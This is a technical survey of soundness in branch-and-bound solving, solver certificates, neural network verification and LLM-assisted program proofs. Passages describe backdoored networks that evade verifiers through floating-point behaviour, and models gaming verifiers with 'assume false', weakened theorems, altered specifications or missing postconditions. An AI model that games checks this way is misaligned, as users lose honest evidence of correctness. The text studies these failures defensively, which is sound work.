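Rounding can't make the choice of branching variable or the order of the cases wrong, since any choice is correct. But Hoen and Gleixner (2024) point out in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* that it can make a solver wrongly discard a case, because the solver relies on a computed bound to do so. They reduced SCIP to plain branch and bound and rechecked its conclusion at every leaf in exact arithmetic.

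On 57 easy problems, SCIP was wrong at 0.0002% of about 20 million leaves. On 50 problems that other researchers had selected for their numerical difficulty, it was wrong at 0.005% of about 8 million. These rates are low, but an error at one leaf can make the final answer wrong. On a problem called AIM-200, SCIP wrongly discarded one of 7,414 leaves and reported that no solution exists, although the true optimum is 200. When Hoen and Gleixner reordered the variables and constraints, SCIP made one mistake in 9,534 leaves and gave the same false answer. On another problem, it made 39 unjustified decisions and still found the right optimum. Tightening the tolerance for violated constraints from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ removed many errors but not all, and it made the search trees larger.

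These rounding errors weaken the argument that a bad learned branching rule can only slow the solver down. The rule affects which leaves the solver reaches, so if the bounds are unreliable, it can also affect the answer. Training the rule for speed could even favour splits that trigger these errors, just as it could favour splits that trigger a bug in a SAT solver.

### Safe bounds

In 2004 Neumaier and Shcherbina published a cheap repair, which corrects each bound after the solver has computed it. The previous section's example maximises 5x + 4y subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6. Multiplying these inequalities by 0.75 and 0.5 and adding them proves that 5x + 4y is at most 21. Suppose the solver returns 0.7499 instead of 0.75 (a real rounding error would be far smaller). The sum is then

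4.9994x + 3.9996y ≤ 20.9976.

A solver that ignores the change in the coefficients would treat 20.9976 as a bound on 5x + 4y and round it down to 20. The optimum is 20, but this sum does not prove it.

The sum falls short of the objective by 0.0006x + 0.0004y. Since the constraints imply x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 3, this shortfall is at most 0.0036. Adding it gives 5x + 4y ≤ 21.0012, which is slightly weaker than the best bound but true. The computer can do the whole calculation in floating-point arithmetic if it uses *directed rounding*, which rounds every intermediate result in the direction that weakens the bound.

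The correction works for any nonnegative multipliers, but it needs limits on the variables. If x could be as large as a million, the shortfall in the example could be about 600, which would make the bound useless, and if x had no limit, there would be no bound. With fast floating-point methods such as this one, Hoen and Gleixner confirmed 94% of the leaves of the easy problems and 99.7% of the leaves of the difficult ones. For easy problems with unlimited variables, the figure fell to 65%, and most of the remaining leaves needed a slow exact solver.

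### Exact solving in SCIP

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes how version 10 of SCIP can solve mixed-integer linear programs without tolerances. The solver reads coefficients as fractions, because a number such as 0.1 has no exact binary form. It uses safe bounds at most of the nodes and calls an exact linear programming solver when those bounds fail or when an exact answer is likely to help. If a heuristic proposes an approximate solution, SCIP rounds the integer variables, fixes them and solves for the remaining variables exactly.

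In SCIP's exact solving mode, strong branching still runs in floating-point arithmetic. SCIP uses the results only to choose a branching variable and no longer to narrow any variable's range, so errors in them can only slow the search. A learned branching rule could replace strong branching under the same restriction. SCIP runs only add-ons that their programmers have marked as safe for exact solving, but marking an add-on doesn't test whether it is safe.

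Hojny and colleagues compared the exact mode with default SCIP on MIPLIB problems, running each problem three times with a two-hour limit. Of the 350 runs that at least one configuration finished, the exact mode finished 161 and default SCIP 342. The exact mode was about ten times slower on average. It was only three to four times slower than a floating-point version restricted to the same features, so much of the gap comes from techniques that nobody has yet made exact.

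### VIPR certificates

Exact arithmetic does not protect against bugs in SCIP's code. SCIP can therefore write a certificate in a format called VIPR, which *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced. Like a SAT proof, it is a list of statements that a checker confirms one at a time, but the statements are linear inequalities and the checker calculates with fractions. For the small example, a certificate gives the solution (4, 0), with value 20, and then proves that no solution is better:

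1. Assume y ≤ 1.
2. Add 5/6 of the first constraint to 2/3 of step 1. This gives 5x + 4y ≤ 62/3, or about 20.67.
3. Round down, since x and y are whole numbers: 5x + 4y ≤ 20.
4. Assume y ≥ 2.
5. Add five times the second constraint to six times −y ≤ −2. This gives 5x + 4y ≤ 18.
6. Every whole number is at most 1 or at least 2, so 5x + 4y ≤ 20 holds without either assumption.

The certificate has the same form whether a neural network or a hand-written rule chose to split on y. A worse choice would only have made the list longer.

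The reference checker is a C++ program, and CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists a formally verified one, cake_vipr. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (Wood, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) instead translates each certificate into a formula for an SMT solver. This work also exposed ambiguities in the format's definition that could lead two checkers to interpret the same certificate differently.

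A VIPR certificate from SCIP covers the search but not presolving, so it proves optimality only for the simplified problem, though a checker can still confirm that the solution is valid for the original. Presolving can have its own certificate, but so far only for problems with integer data and only 0-1 variables. The VIPR certificate also contains its own copy of the problem, so *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) adds a separate program, written in the proof assistant Coq, to check that copy. If SCIP uses cutting planes, as it does by default, the certificate is incomplete until users run a script that fills in the missing steps, as described in SCIP's *How to use the numerically exact solving mode*. Nobody has to trust the script, because the checker runs after it.

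*RPX* (2026) applies a similar check when an AI agent reformulates a problem before solving it. The check doesn't require solving either version. On 240 pairs of problems, the median certificate was 8.5 megabytes and the median check took 0.3 seconds. The largest certificate was about a gigabyte, and the slowest check took 58 seconds.

### Certificates from an untrusted solver

Hojny and colleagues state that writing and checking a VIPR certificate takes no longer than solving the problem. The certificate's size can be a bigger obstacle. Chvátal's conjecture, an open question about families of sets, has a version for each number n of elements. SCIP's exact mode settled n = 8 in about five days without writing a certificate. Looney, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory*, report that a single certificate would have exceeded a terabyte, too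 much for the checker. They split the problem into parts whose certificates were small enough for the checker to handle.

Vorc, the tool presented in Szeider's *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers* (2026), produces certificates without an exact solver. It runs its own branch and bound, using Gurobi as an untrusted source of multipliers at each node. It replaces each multiplier with a nearby fraction with a denominator of at most a million, corrects the coefficients using the variables' limits, as in safe bounding, and tests the result exactly. If the test fails, it tries again with larger denominators, up to 10¹⁸.

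On 69 generated problems that both tools could certify, Vorc's certificates were on average 14 times smaller than SCIP's. On 223 MIPLIB problems, with an hour for each, Vorc certified 21 and SCIP 33, and seven of these were certified by both. One of the seven needed 1 GB with Vorc and 4.8 GB with SCIP. Together the tools certified only 47 of the 223, so users still have to rely on a floating-point solver for most hard problems of practical size.

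### Verifying a neural network

The same methods can prove statements about neural networks. A network that classifies images computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The property that researchers most often verify is *robustness*, which means that small changes to an image do not change its class. Let x* be an image that the network assigns to class t, and let ε be the largest allowed change to any pixel. The network is robust at x* if

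for every image x whose pixels all lie within ε of those of x*, and for every other class i, score_t(x) − score_i(x) ≥ 0.

Most verifiers handle networks of *ReLU units*. Such a unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The verifier first works out a range for z, from l to u. If l is at least 0, the output is simply z, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. If the range extends to both sides of zero, the verifier replaces the unit by a *relaxation*, a pair of straight lines that enclose its output. A simple version, used in the verifier DeepPoly, is

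0 ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The verifier carries these bounds through the network, layer by layer, until it has a lower bound on each difference between scores.

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and the difference between its two scores is ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1. The true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. The relaxation allows ReLU(x) to be 0 even when x is 1, so the verifier gets a lower bound of −0.4, which is too low to prove robustness. It can then split on the unit. If x ≤ 0, the difference is −0.5x + 0.1, and if x ≥ 0, it is 0.5x + 0.1. Both are at least 0.1, so the network is robust.

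This is branch and bound, with the two states of a unit in place of two ranges of an integer variable. The verifier may split on any unit, because z is always at most 0 or at least 0. Splitting first on units that don't affect the bound wastes time, as branching on irrelevant variables does in SAT, but it doesn't change the verdict as long as every bound is valid.

In 2020 Jingyue Lu and M. Pawan Kumar trained a graph neural network to choose the splits by imitating strong branching. The network roughly halved both the number of cases and the running time compared with the best hand-designed rule. Language models now also write such rules, and the rule from Hou and colleagues' system, described in the previous section, also speeds up verification problems stated as mixed-integer programs.

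### Counterexamples to verified robustness

Several verifiers have turned out to compute invalid bounds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, which states robustness as a mixed-integer program and solves it with Gurobi. They worked with networks trained to be robust and looked for images that MIPVerify certified and the network nevertheless misclassified after a permitted change. The attack had three steps:

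1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove robustness, so that darkening it by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Have MIPVerify find the permitted change that comes closest to altering the class.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, within the permitted limit, until the real network gives a different class.

Jia and Rinard used 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs, and ran each network with five implementations of the same arithmetic. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, 66 of them with photographs. Winograd convolution, a fast method that had the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of the successes. Because they searched for images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, the results measure what an attacker can achieve, not how often a certified image is at risk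 by chance.

This attack failed against CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, which proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits and for none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard then built a network to make CROWN give wrong results, and found counterexamples for all five implementations. They reject the precaution of verifying a slightly larger change than one claims, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, because an attacker who designs the network can magnify the rounding error.

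### The verified model and the deployed network

A verifier with valid bounds can still certify a network that fails in use, because its proof assumes exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on how the computer does the arithmetic. One unit computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, which gives 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision, a format with about seven digits. Another adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts a huge number. This gives 512 when calculated from left to right, but 0 if the huge number is added first, because each 1 is then lost to rounding. They connected such units to a *backdoor*, a hidden part of the network that changes its answers when the unit's output indicates a chosen precision or order of addition.

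They put the backdoors into a network that recognises 98.11% of handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell to 0.11% when a backdoor was active. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. Three of the backdoors react to the order of addition, and the table lists these by how hard they are for a verifier to detect. The second column gives the number of combinations of software library, processor type and batch size (the number of images processed together) that activated the backdoor.

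| Backdoor reacts to | Active in | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | The targeted format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 settings | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 settings | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 settings | 10 of 10 |

The network with the first of the order backdoors ran normally on a graphics processor when PyTorch processed ten images at a time, but failed when it processed one. The hardest backdoor never became active in these tests. Szász and colleagues still count it against the verifiers, since it is hard to list all the orders of addition that a complex system might use. The backdoor for number formats is stronger evidence, because it did become active and every verifier missed it.

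This attack requires control over the network's weights. It matters most to someone who receives a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to decide whether it is safe.

### What each remedy covers

The network is robust when computed in exact arithmetic, so a verifier that used exact arithmetic would not have exposed these backdoors. The remedies address different faults, so a user may need several.

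| Remedy | Covers | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates with an exact checker | Rounding and bugs in the verifier's search | Translation of the network into constraints; rounding in the deployed network |
| Automatic proofs of bounding rules | Mathematical mistakes in the rules | Bugs and rounding in the code that applies them; rounding in the deployed network |
| Bounds that follow the deployed arithmetic | Rounding in one known deployment | Other hardware, software or batch sizes |
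| Networks with integer arithmetic | Dependence on the order of addition | Bugs in the verifier |

Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz added certificates to the verifier Marabou in 2022. A certificate consists of the tree of splits and, for each leaf, multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the method produced proofs in almost all cases and added little running time. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a verifier that discards a case only after an exact check of this kind. One check takes time proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. With such a check, neither a learned choice of splits nor a faulty numerical solver can cause a false proof. But the ranges l and u also need proofs, because a wrong range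 can exclude an input that violates the property.

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that checks the bounding rules themselves. A user writes the rules in a small language, and ProveSound has an SMT solver search for a case in which a rule's bounds fail to enclose the true output. Suppose someone mistyped the upper line for ReLU as uz/(u − l). For l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, this gives 0.5, but the unit outputs 1, so the solver would find the mistake. Some rules refer to units several layers back, and a proof for one network does not establish that the rule is sound in another. ProveSound therefore checks each rule on a symbolic fragment that represents every place in any network where the rule could apply, so one proof covers networks with any number of layers. People had previously written these proofs by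 hand.

Closing the gap to the deployed network requires knowing how it does its arithmetic. Szász and colleagues prove that simple interval bounds are valid if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the deployed network and with the same precision and rounding. On parallel hardware the order can vary from run to run, so the verifier would have to find the order that gives the lowest result, a problem they suspect is NP-hard. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network's weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, coarse enough for rounding to remove any error. The network then in effect computes with integers, whose sum is the same in every order. As of 2020, however, researchers had studied robust training far less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

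## Invariants and program proofs proposed by language models

A program loop may repeat any number of times, so a proof cannot go through the repetitions one by one. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that remains true however often the loop runs. Finding the invariant is usually the creative part of the proof. A language model can guess one, and a solver can then check whether it works.

### Inductive invariants

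Suppose a program repeats a step S for as long as a condition B holds. It starts in a state that satisfies P, and we want to prove that Q holds when the loop ends. An *inductive invariant* is a formula I that meets three conditions:

1. Start: if P holds, then I holds.
2. Step: if I and B hold, then I still holds after one run of S.
3. End: if I holds and B does not, then Q holds.

The first two conditions imply that I is true after any number of repetitions, and the third implies that Q is true when the loop stops. The formula is therefore a certificate, and any proposer may supply it.

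As an example, a program sets x to 0 and adds 2 while x is below 9, and we want to prove that x = 10 at the end. Suppose a model guesses "x ≤ 10". An SMT solver tests each condition by looking for a value of x that violates it:

- Start: 0 ≤ 10, so there is no violation.
- Step: a whole number below 9 is at most 8, so adding 2 gives at most 10. Again there is no violation.
- End: the loop stops when x is at least 9, so the guess leaves both 9 and 10 possible. The solver returns x = 9 as a counterexample.

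The program never reaches 9, but the guess is too weak to show this. The model receives the counterexample and proposes "x ≤ 10 and x is even". This holds at the start, and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. At the end, x is 9 or 10, and only 10 is even, so the proof is complete.

The form of the counterexample depends on which condition fails, as Fan, Yu and colleagues explain in *LimICE* (2026). The guess "x ≥ 1" fails at the start, so the next guess must allow x = 0. The check can also reject a guess that is true throughout the real run, such as "x is not 9", which fails the step condition because adding 2 to 7 gives 9. The solver then returns the pair (7, 9), and the next guess must exclude 7 or allow 9.

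LimICE also keeps partial successes. It would store "x ≤ 10", which passes the first two conditions, and look for a second formula that excludes 9. A language model suggests simple comparisons, a search program combines them, and an older learning method based on decision trees takes over if this fails. LimICE solved 349 of 367 problems with linear arithmetic, in 15 seconds on average, and 47 of 50 nonlinear ones. With a small model of 7 billion parameters, it solved 326 of the linear problems and 32 of the nonlinear ones. No tool can solve every such problem, because finding invariants is undecidable in general.

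### Using a guess only after proving it

Some verifiers find invariants without a language model, but a good guess from one can save them time. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has the verifier check in parallel whether the guess is always true at the start of each loop iteration and whether the claim being verified follows when the guess is assumed.

| Guess | Claim, assuming the guess | Verdict on the claim |
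|---|---|---|
| Proved | Proved | True |
| Not proved | Proved | Undecided |
| Proved or not | Refuted | False |
| Proved or not | Undecided | Undecided |

The second row is essential for soundness because an assumption makes the verifier ignore every run that violates it. If a model guesses "x = 0" in the example, the verifier ignores the run as soon as x becomes 2. No run then reaches the end of the loop, so the verifier can "prove" any claim about the final value, even x = 11. The third row is safe without a proof of the guess, because a run that violates the claim under the assumption is also a run of the original program.

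Wei and colleagues tested this on 866 C programs with the verifier UAutomizer. With guesses from GPT-5.2 and a limit of 60 seconds, it solved 21 programs that it could not solve alone in that time. With a limit of 500 seconds, the gain fell to one program. They also examined 50 guesses from the three best models, all of which had led to timeouts. Only seven were wrong, but 19 merely repeated the claim and nine were trivial. The method did better on a set of harder programs, solving 24 with the guesses when UAutomizer alone could solve none in ten minutes.

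*Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026) describes running the ordinary verifier in parallel with the attempt that uses the guessed invariant, so that a useless guess causes little delay. This is similar to the pairs of SAT solvers described earlier.

### Ranking functions

An inductive invariant doesn't prove that the loop ends. If the example program added 0 instead of 2, it would run forever, yet "x = 0" would meet all three conditions. The end condition would hold because the loop can't exit when x = 0.

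A *ranking function* supplies the missing proof that the loop terminates. It assigns each program state a whole number that must be nonnegative while the loop continues and must decrease with each repetition. In the original example, 10 − x works, because it is at least 2 while x is below 9 and each repetition lowers it by 2. The values have to be whole numbers because fractions such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 can keep decreasing forever without becoming negative.

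In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model fills in four blanks for each loop, and a verifier checks the completed program. If the check fails, the tool, RAINFALL, translates the verifier's messages into plain language for the next attempt. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL found verified ranking functions for 333 programs (93% of the test set), 22 more than PROTON 2.1, which had won the termination category of the 2026 software verification competition.

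### LLM2Cert: certificates for moving systems

The same method applies to physical systems such as robots and aircraft, whose states change according to equations. A *Lyapunov function*, which resembles a ranking function, is zero at the system's resting point, positive elsewhere, and falls as the system moves. A *barrier function*, which resembles an invariant, is nonnegative in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. It must also be rising wherever it equals zero, so it cannot become negative and the system cannot reach an unsafe state.

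In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol propose such functions for 105 systems. They took 80 of the systems from the literature, extended 11 existing ones and constructed 14 new ones. For some problems, the model also had to propose a control rule.

| Task | What the proof must show | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | States near the resting point stay near it or return to it | 21 of 26 |
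| Region of attraction | Every path from a given set leads to the resting point | 8 of 12 |
| Forward invariance | Some set contains no unsafe states, and no path leaves it | 7 of 13 |
| Safety | No path from the starting states reaches an unsafe state | 45 of 54 |

For each proposal, the program derives a list of conditions and tests them on sample points. Each condition that an SMT solver can handle then goes either to the solvers, with a limit of 30 seconds, or directly to the proof assistant Lean. If a solver finds a counterexample, the model has to propose a new function. If the solvers run out of time or give an inconclusive answer, the condition goes to Lean. The model then writes a proof and Lean checks it with its kernel, the small part that alone decides whether a proof is valid.

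In one safety problem, the starting states form a disc of radius 0.6 around the origin, and the unsafe states form a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed the barrier 1 − x₁² − x₂² and a control rule. SMT solvers confirmed that the rule stays within the permitted limits and that the barrier is positive on the first disc and negative on the second. The remaining condition, that the barrier rises everywhere on the circle where it equals zero, contained a cosine, which two of the four solvers did not support. Another solver required bounds on the variables, and the last, cvc5, ran out of time. The model's third Lean proof succeeded. Of the two earlier attempts, one used a wrong lemma name and the other misapplied a lemma.

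During the proof search, the proposed function and its conditions stay fixed, and the model may write only the proof. Otherwise it could repair a failed proof by weakening the theorem, for example by leaving out a small area around the resting point. Some earlier tools weaken the conditions in such ways by design. Cao and colleagues ran five of them on the 51 systems that at least one could handle. The tools certified 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of these results met the exact conditions. LLM2Cert solved 40 of the 51, although the other tools certified two systems that it could not.

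LLM2Cert solved 81 of the 105 systems, 63 of them without feedback. It solved 57 with SMT solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. When Cao and colleagues rechecked the 81 successful proposals, the solvers confirmed all 41 that involved only polynomials, but only 18 of the other 40. Lean confirmed 34 of those 40 but took about ten minutes per success, while the solvers took a few seconds. In the full run, the solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions and Lean settled 43, so most of the guarantee depends on the solvers.

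More informative error messages also helped the model repair many more proofs. For 26 conditions whose first Lean proof had failed, the model repaired one proof when told only that it had failed, 17 when shown Lean's raw output, and 21 when the program sorted the errors and suggested existing lemmas.

### Proofs of larger programs

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states which conditions a procedure's inputs are assumed to meet (preconditions) and which conditions its results must then meet (postconditions). These conditions and the definitions they use form the *specification*, the formal statement to be proved. A language model can supply the invariants and intermediate steps, and Dafny translates them, the program and the specification into formulas for an SMT solver. Verus does the same for Rust programs.

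DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore the missing proof hints in 782 programs. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the best result when the benchmark was released was 68%, from Claude 3 Opus. In *AxDafny* (2026), Breen, Letson and colleagues reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro by returning Dafny's error messages to the model for up to 20 attempts.

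They also gave GPT-5.5 specifications for 250 competition problems and had it write both the programs and the proofs. A single attempt succeeded on 11.6% of the problems, and repeated attempts with feedback succeeded on 56.4%. They then ran the 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems on the competition's original tests. Only 38 passed. The others gave no wrong answers but ran out of time or memory, which the specifications did not limit.

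Results for Verus vary with the size of the project. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) mentions that one system verified 128 of 129 functions in a set of data structures. *KVerus* (2026) reports that its system succeeded on 51% of tasks from whole code repositories and verified 23 functions that had lacked proofs in CortenMM, an existing Rust project.

An even larger test is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its verification took about 20 person-years and produced more than 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 7 billion parameters trained to suggest one proof step at a time, with the proof assistant Isabelle executing each step. The system proved 77.6% of the seL4 theorems in the paper's benchmark, compared with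 40.3% for Isabelle's automatic tool, Sledgehammer. It proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines.

### Assumptions and missing specifications

Dafny and Verus have an *assume* statement that makes the verifier accept a fact without proof. People use it as a placeholder while they work on a difficult proof. But a model judged only by whether the verifier accepts its output can write "assume x = 10" after the loop in the earlier example, and the verifier will accept the claim whatever the loop does. After "assume false", the verifier will accept any claim. The final version must therefore contain no assumption that the user has not approved.

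Antoneac and colleagues had Claude verify a doubly linked list. The first version contained 75 assumptions, and further work reduced these to 11. Verus then reported 45 verified functions and no errors, but this result holds only if the 11 assumptions are true.

AxDafny rejects any file that contains an assumption or a command to skip a proof, accept an axiom or trust outside code. It also checks that all the original preconditions and postconditions are still present. A model could still add a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs, so the benchmark also requires the given specification to remain unchanged. Another language model checks for other tricks, such as redefining a term to make the specification trivial, but it may miss some. LLM2Cert is stricter. The model supplies only the proof, and LLM2Cert rejects it if Lean reports that it depends on anything beyond three standard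 axioms.

These rules do not help if the specification requires too little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system that generates verified code and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. Instead, they had only example results, which Dafny assumes during verification and tests when the program runs. For these programs, acceptance showed properties such as termination, but not that the results were right.

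In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, a model also writes the specification, and every program must have a postcondition that refers to it. On two benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests, which suggests the specifications often left out part of the task.

### Trusting the solver and the translation

Dafny and Verus accept a program when an SMT solver reports that none of its verification conditions has a counterexample. If that report is wrong, the verifier can certify a false claim, whereas a wrongly reported counterexample only loses the user a proof. The solver is therefore part of the trusted computing base, even though it is a large program.

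Established solvers have soundness bugs, as AI-written ones do. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one found during tests of NAVe, a verifier for programs that use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The solver cvc5 reported that the equation 2a + b = 4 has no solution in arithmetic modulo a large prime, although a = 0 and b = 4 is a solution.

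The solver had treated a and b as the digits of a two-digit binary number. Such a number is at most 3, so the solver ruled out 4. This is valid only if a and b are each 0 or 1, which the solver had not yet checked. The fix moved six lines of code and became part of cvc5 on 27 February 2026. Until then, a verifier that relied on this part of cvc5 could have reported a faulty program as safe.

Such bugs are not isolated. *Once4All* (2025), which presents a tool for testing SMT solvers, mentions a collection of about 3,700 formulas that triggered bugs in Z3, cvc5 and other solvers. Some of these bugs only crash the solver rather than produce a wrong answer.

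The software that translates programs into conditions can also be wrong. For example, x + 1 > x is true for all whole numbers, but on many computers adding 1 to the largest 32-bit number wraps around to the smallest. If the translation ignores this, even a correct solver will confirm a claim that is false for the real program. NAVe translates twice, first from the source program to an intermediate language and then from there to formulas for cvc5.

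We don't need to trust a solver if a separate checker tests its proofs. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) shows, for an example program, that Z3 can write out a proof for a condition from Verus. Philipp's verified checkers, described earlier, checked proofs for thousands of Z3's answers about Rust programs. Similarly, Sledgehammer sends a goal to several solvers and, if one succeeds, tries to rebuild the argument as an Isabelle proof. If this fails, the goal remains unproved.

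A solver's proof does not cover the translation of the program into logical conditions, but in the seL4 project, Isabelle checks that step too. A tool derives these conditions by applying lemmas that Isabelle has already proved, so a bug in the tool can make a proof fail but cannot produce a false theorem. Users still have to trust the formal description of what the program does.

### Two bugs beside a verified program

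In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean and proved theorems about it. One theorem states that compressing any data of less than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. This theorem covers only files that the library's own compressor produced, so it does not cover a file constructed by an attacker.

The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of the finished library. A programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then had the agent search for faults. The agent ran the program about 105 million times on automatically varied inputs over roughly 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

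One bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs. The reader takes the size of the compressed data from the file's header and requests that much memory without comparing it with the actual file size. A 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes therefore crashes the program.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, it requests n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and may write far more data than fits. When the post appeared, the bug affected every version of Lean 4, and a fix was awaiting approval. The proofs about lean-zip could not rule out the bug because they assume that the runtime works correctly.

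## Learned proof search checked by a small kernel

Proof assistants such as Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) use a small kernel to decide whether a proof is complete, whereas Dafny and Verus rely on a much larger SMT solver. A learned component can therefore choose the lemmas, suggest single steps or write the whole proof, and the kernel will still reject anything that does not follow.

### Two kernel designs

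In an LCF system, such as Isabelle or HOL Light, a theorem is a value of a protected data type. Any code may store or inspect such a value, but only the kernel's functions can create one, and each of these functions implements one axiom or rule of inference. For example, the rule *modus ponens* derives B from A and "A implies B". Its function takes two theorems and checks whether one is an implication whose left side is the other. If so, it returns the right side as a new theorem; otherwise, it raises an error.

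As in Milner's original LCF, the programming language enforces the protection, so the user has to trust it as well as the kernel.

In Lean and Rocq, the search instead builds a *proof term*, a data structure that records the whole argument, and the kernel checks it afterwards. These systems treat a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel checks a proof by type checking, just as a compiler rejects a program that passes a word to a function that expects a number. The term is a certificate, so other kernels can check it too.

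### From a suggestion to the kernel

Suppose we have a proof a of A and a proof f of "A implies B", and the goal is B. A language model receives this as text and suggests the *tactic* "apply f". A tactic is a command that runs a small program on the current goals. Here the program matches the conclusion of f with the goal, records the unfinished term "f ?", and makes A the new goal. The model then suggests "exact a", which fills the gap and gives the term "f a", meaning f applied to a.

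The kernel now checks the term without regard to the tactics that built it. It checks that f takes a proof of A and that a is a proof of A, so "f a" is a proof of B. B is the statement to be proved, so the kernel accepts the term.

Suggestions can go wrong in several ways:

| Suggestion for the goal B | Result |
|---|---|
| "exact g" | Lean finds nothing named g |
| "exact a" | The tactic fails, because a proves A and not B |
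| "have c : A := a" | The tactic succeeds but only restates A, so the goal B remains |
| A faulty tactic that builds the term "a f" | The kernel rejects the term, because a is not a function |

Soundness depends only on the kernel's check. Errors raised before that check save time by stopping bad attempts, but tactics can be long programs with bugs, and users can add new tactics.

A model can also write the proof term directly. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) gives the example "P and Q implies Q and P". Its proof is a function that takes a pair of proofs (p, q) and returns (q, p). If the model writes a function that returns (p, q) instead, it has proved "P and Q implies P and Q", and the kernel rejects the term because its type differs from the statement.

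A valid step can still produce a goal that cannot be proved. For example, Lean allows a search to try to prove "A or B" by proving B, even if only A is true. The search then has to return to the earlier goal and try A.

### Choosing lemmas

A proof usually draws on earlier theorems, and there are many to choose from. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). An automatic prover that receives all of them has too many possible steps to search, so many systems first select a few theorems that look relevant. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) mentions an earlier system, ReProver, which retrieves lemmas from Mathlib and passes them to a language model.

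The kernel has already checked every theorem in the library, so selecting the wrong lemmas cannot introduce a false premise. Irrelevant lemmas slow the search, and leaving out a needed one can make the proof impossible to find.

### Choosing clauses in a saturation prover

Isabelle's Sledgehammer sends its goals to automatic provers, some of which are *saturation provers*, such as E and Vampire. These work with clauses whose variables can stand for any object. The prover adds the negation of the conjecture to the axioms, converts everything into clauses and looks for a contradiction. *The Isabelle ENIGMA* (2022) describes the main loop, which keeps a set of processed clauses, empty at first, and a set of unprocessed ones:

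1. Select one unprocessed clause, the *given clause*.
2. Make every possible inference between it and the processed clauses, and add the results to the unprocessed set.
3. Move the given clause to the processed set.

Each inference is sound, so if the prover derives the empty clause, the axioms and the negated conjecture contradict each other whatever order it used. The order does affect completeness. Suppose the clauses are:

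- 0 is a number
- if x is a number, then x + 1 is a number
- p
- not p

A prover whose heuristic always picks clauses about numbers first will derive that 1 is a number, then 2, then 3, and so on forever. It never selects p and "not p", which would give a contradiction in one step.

The usual remedy is a *fair* selection rule, one that leaves no clause unprocessed forever. For example, a learned model may choose nine clauses out of ten, while the prover takes the oldest unprocessed clause every tenth time. If a clause has k − 1 older clauses ahead of it, every tenth selection removes one of them, so the prover selects the clause within 10k steps, however bad the model's scores are.

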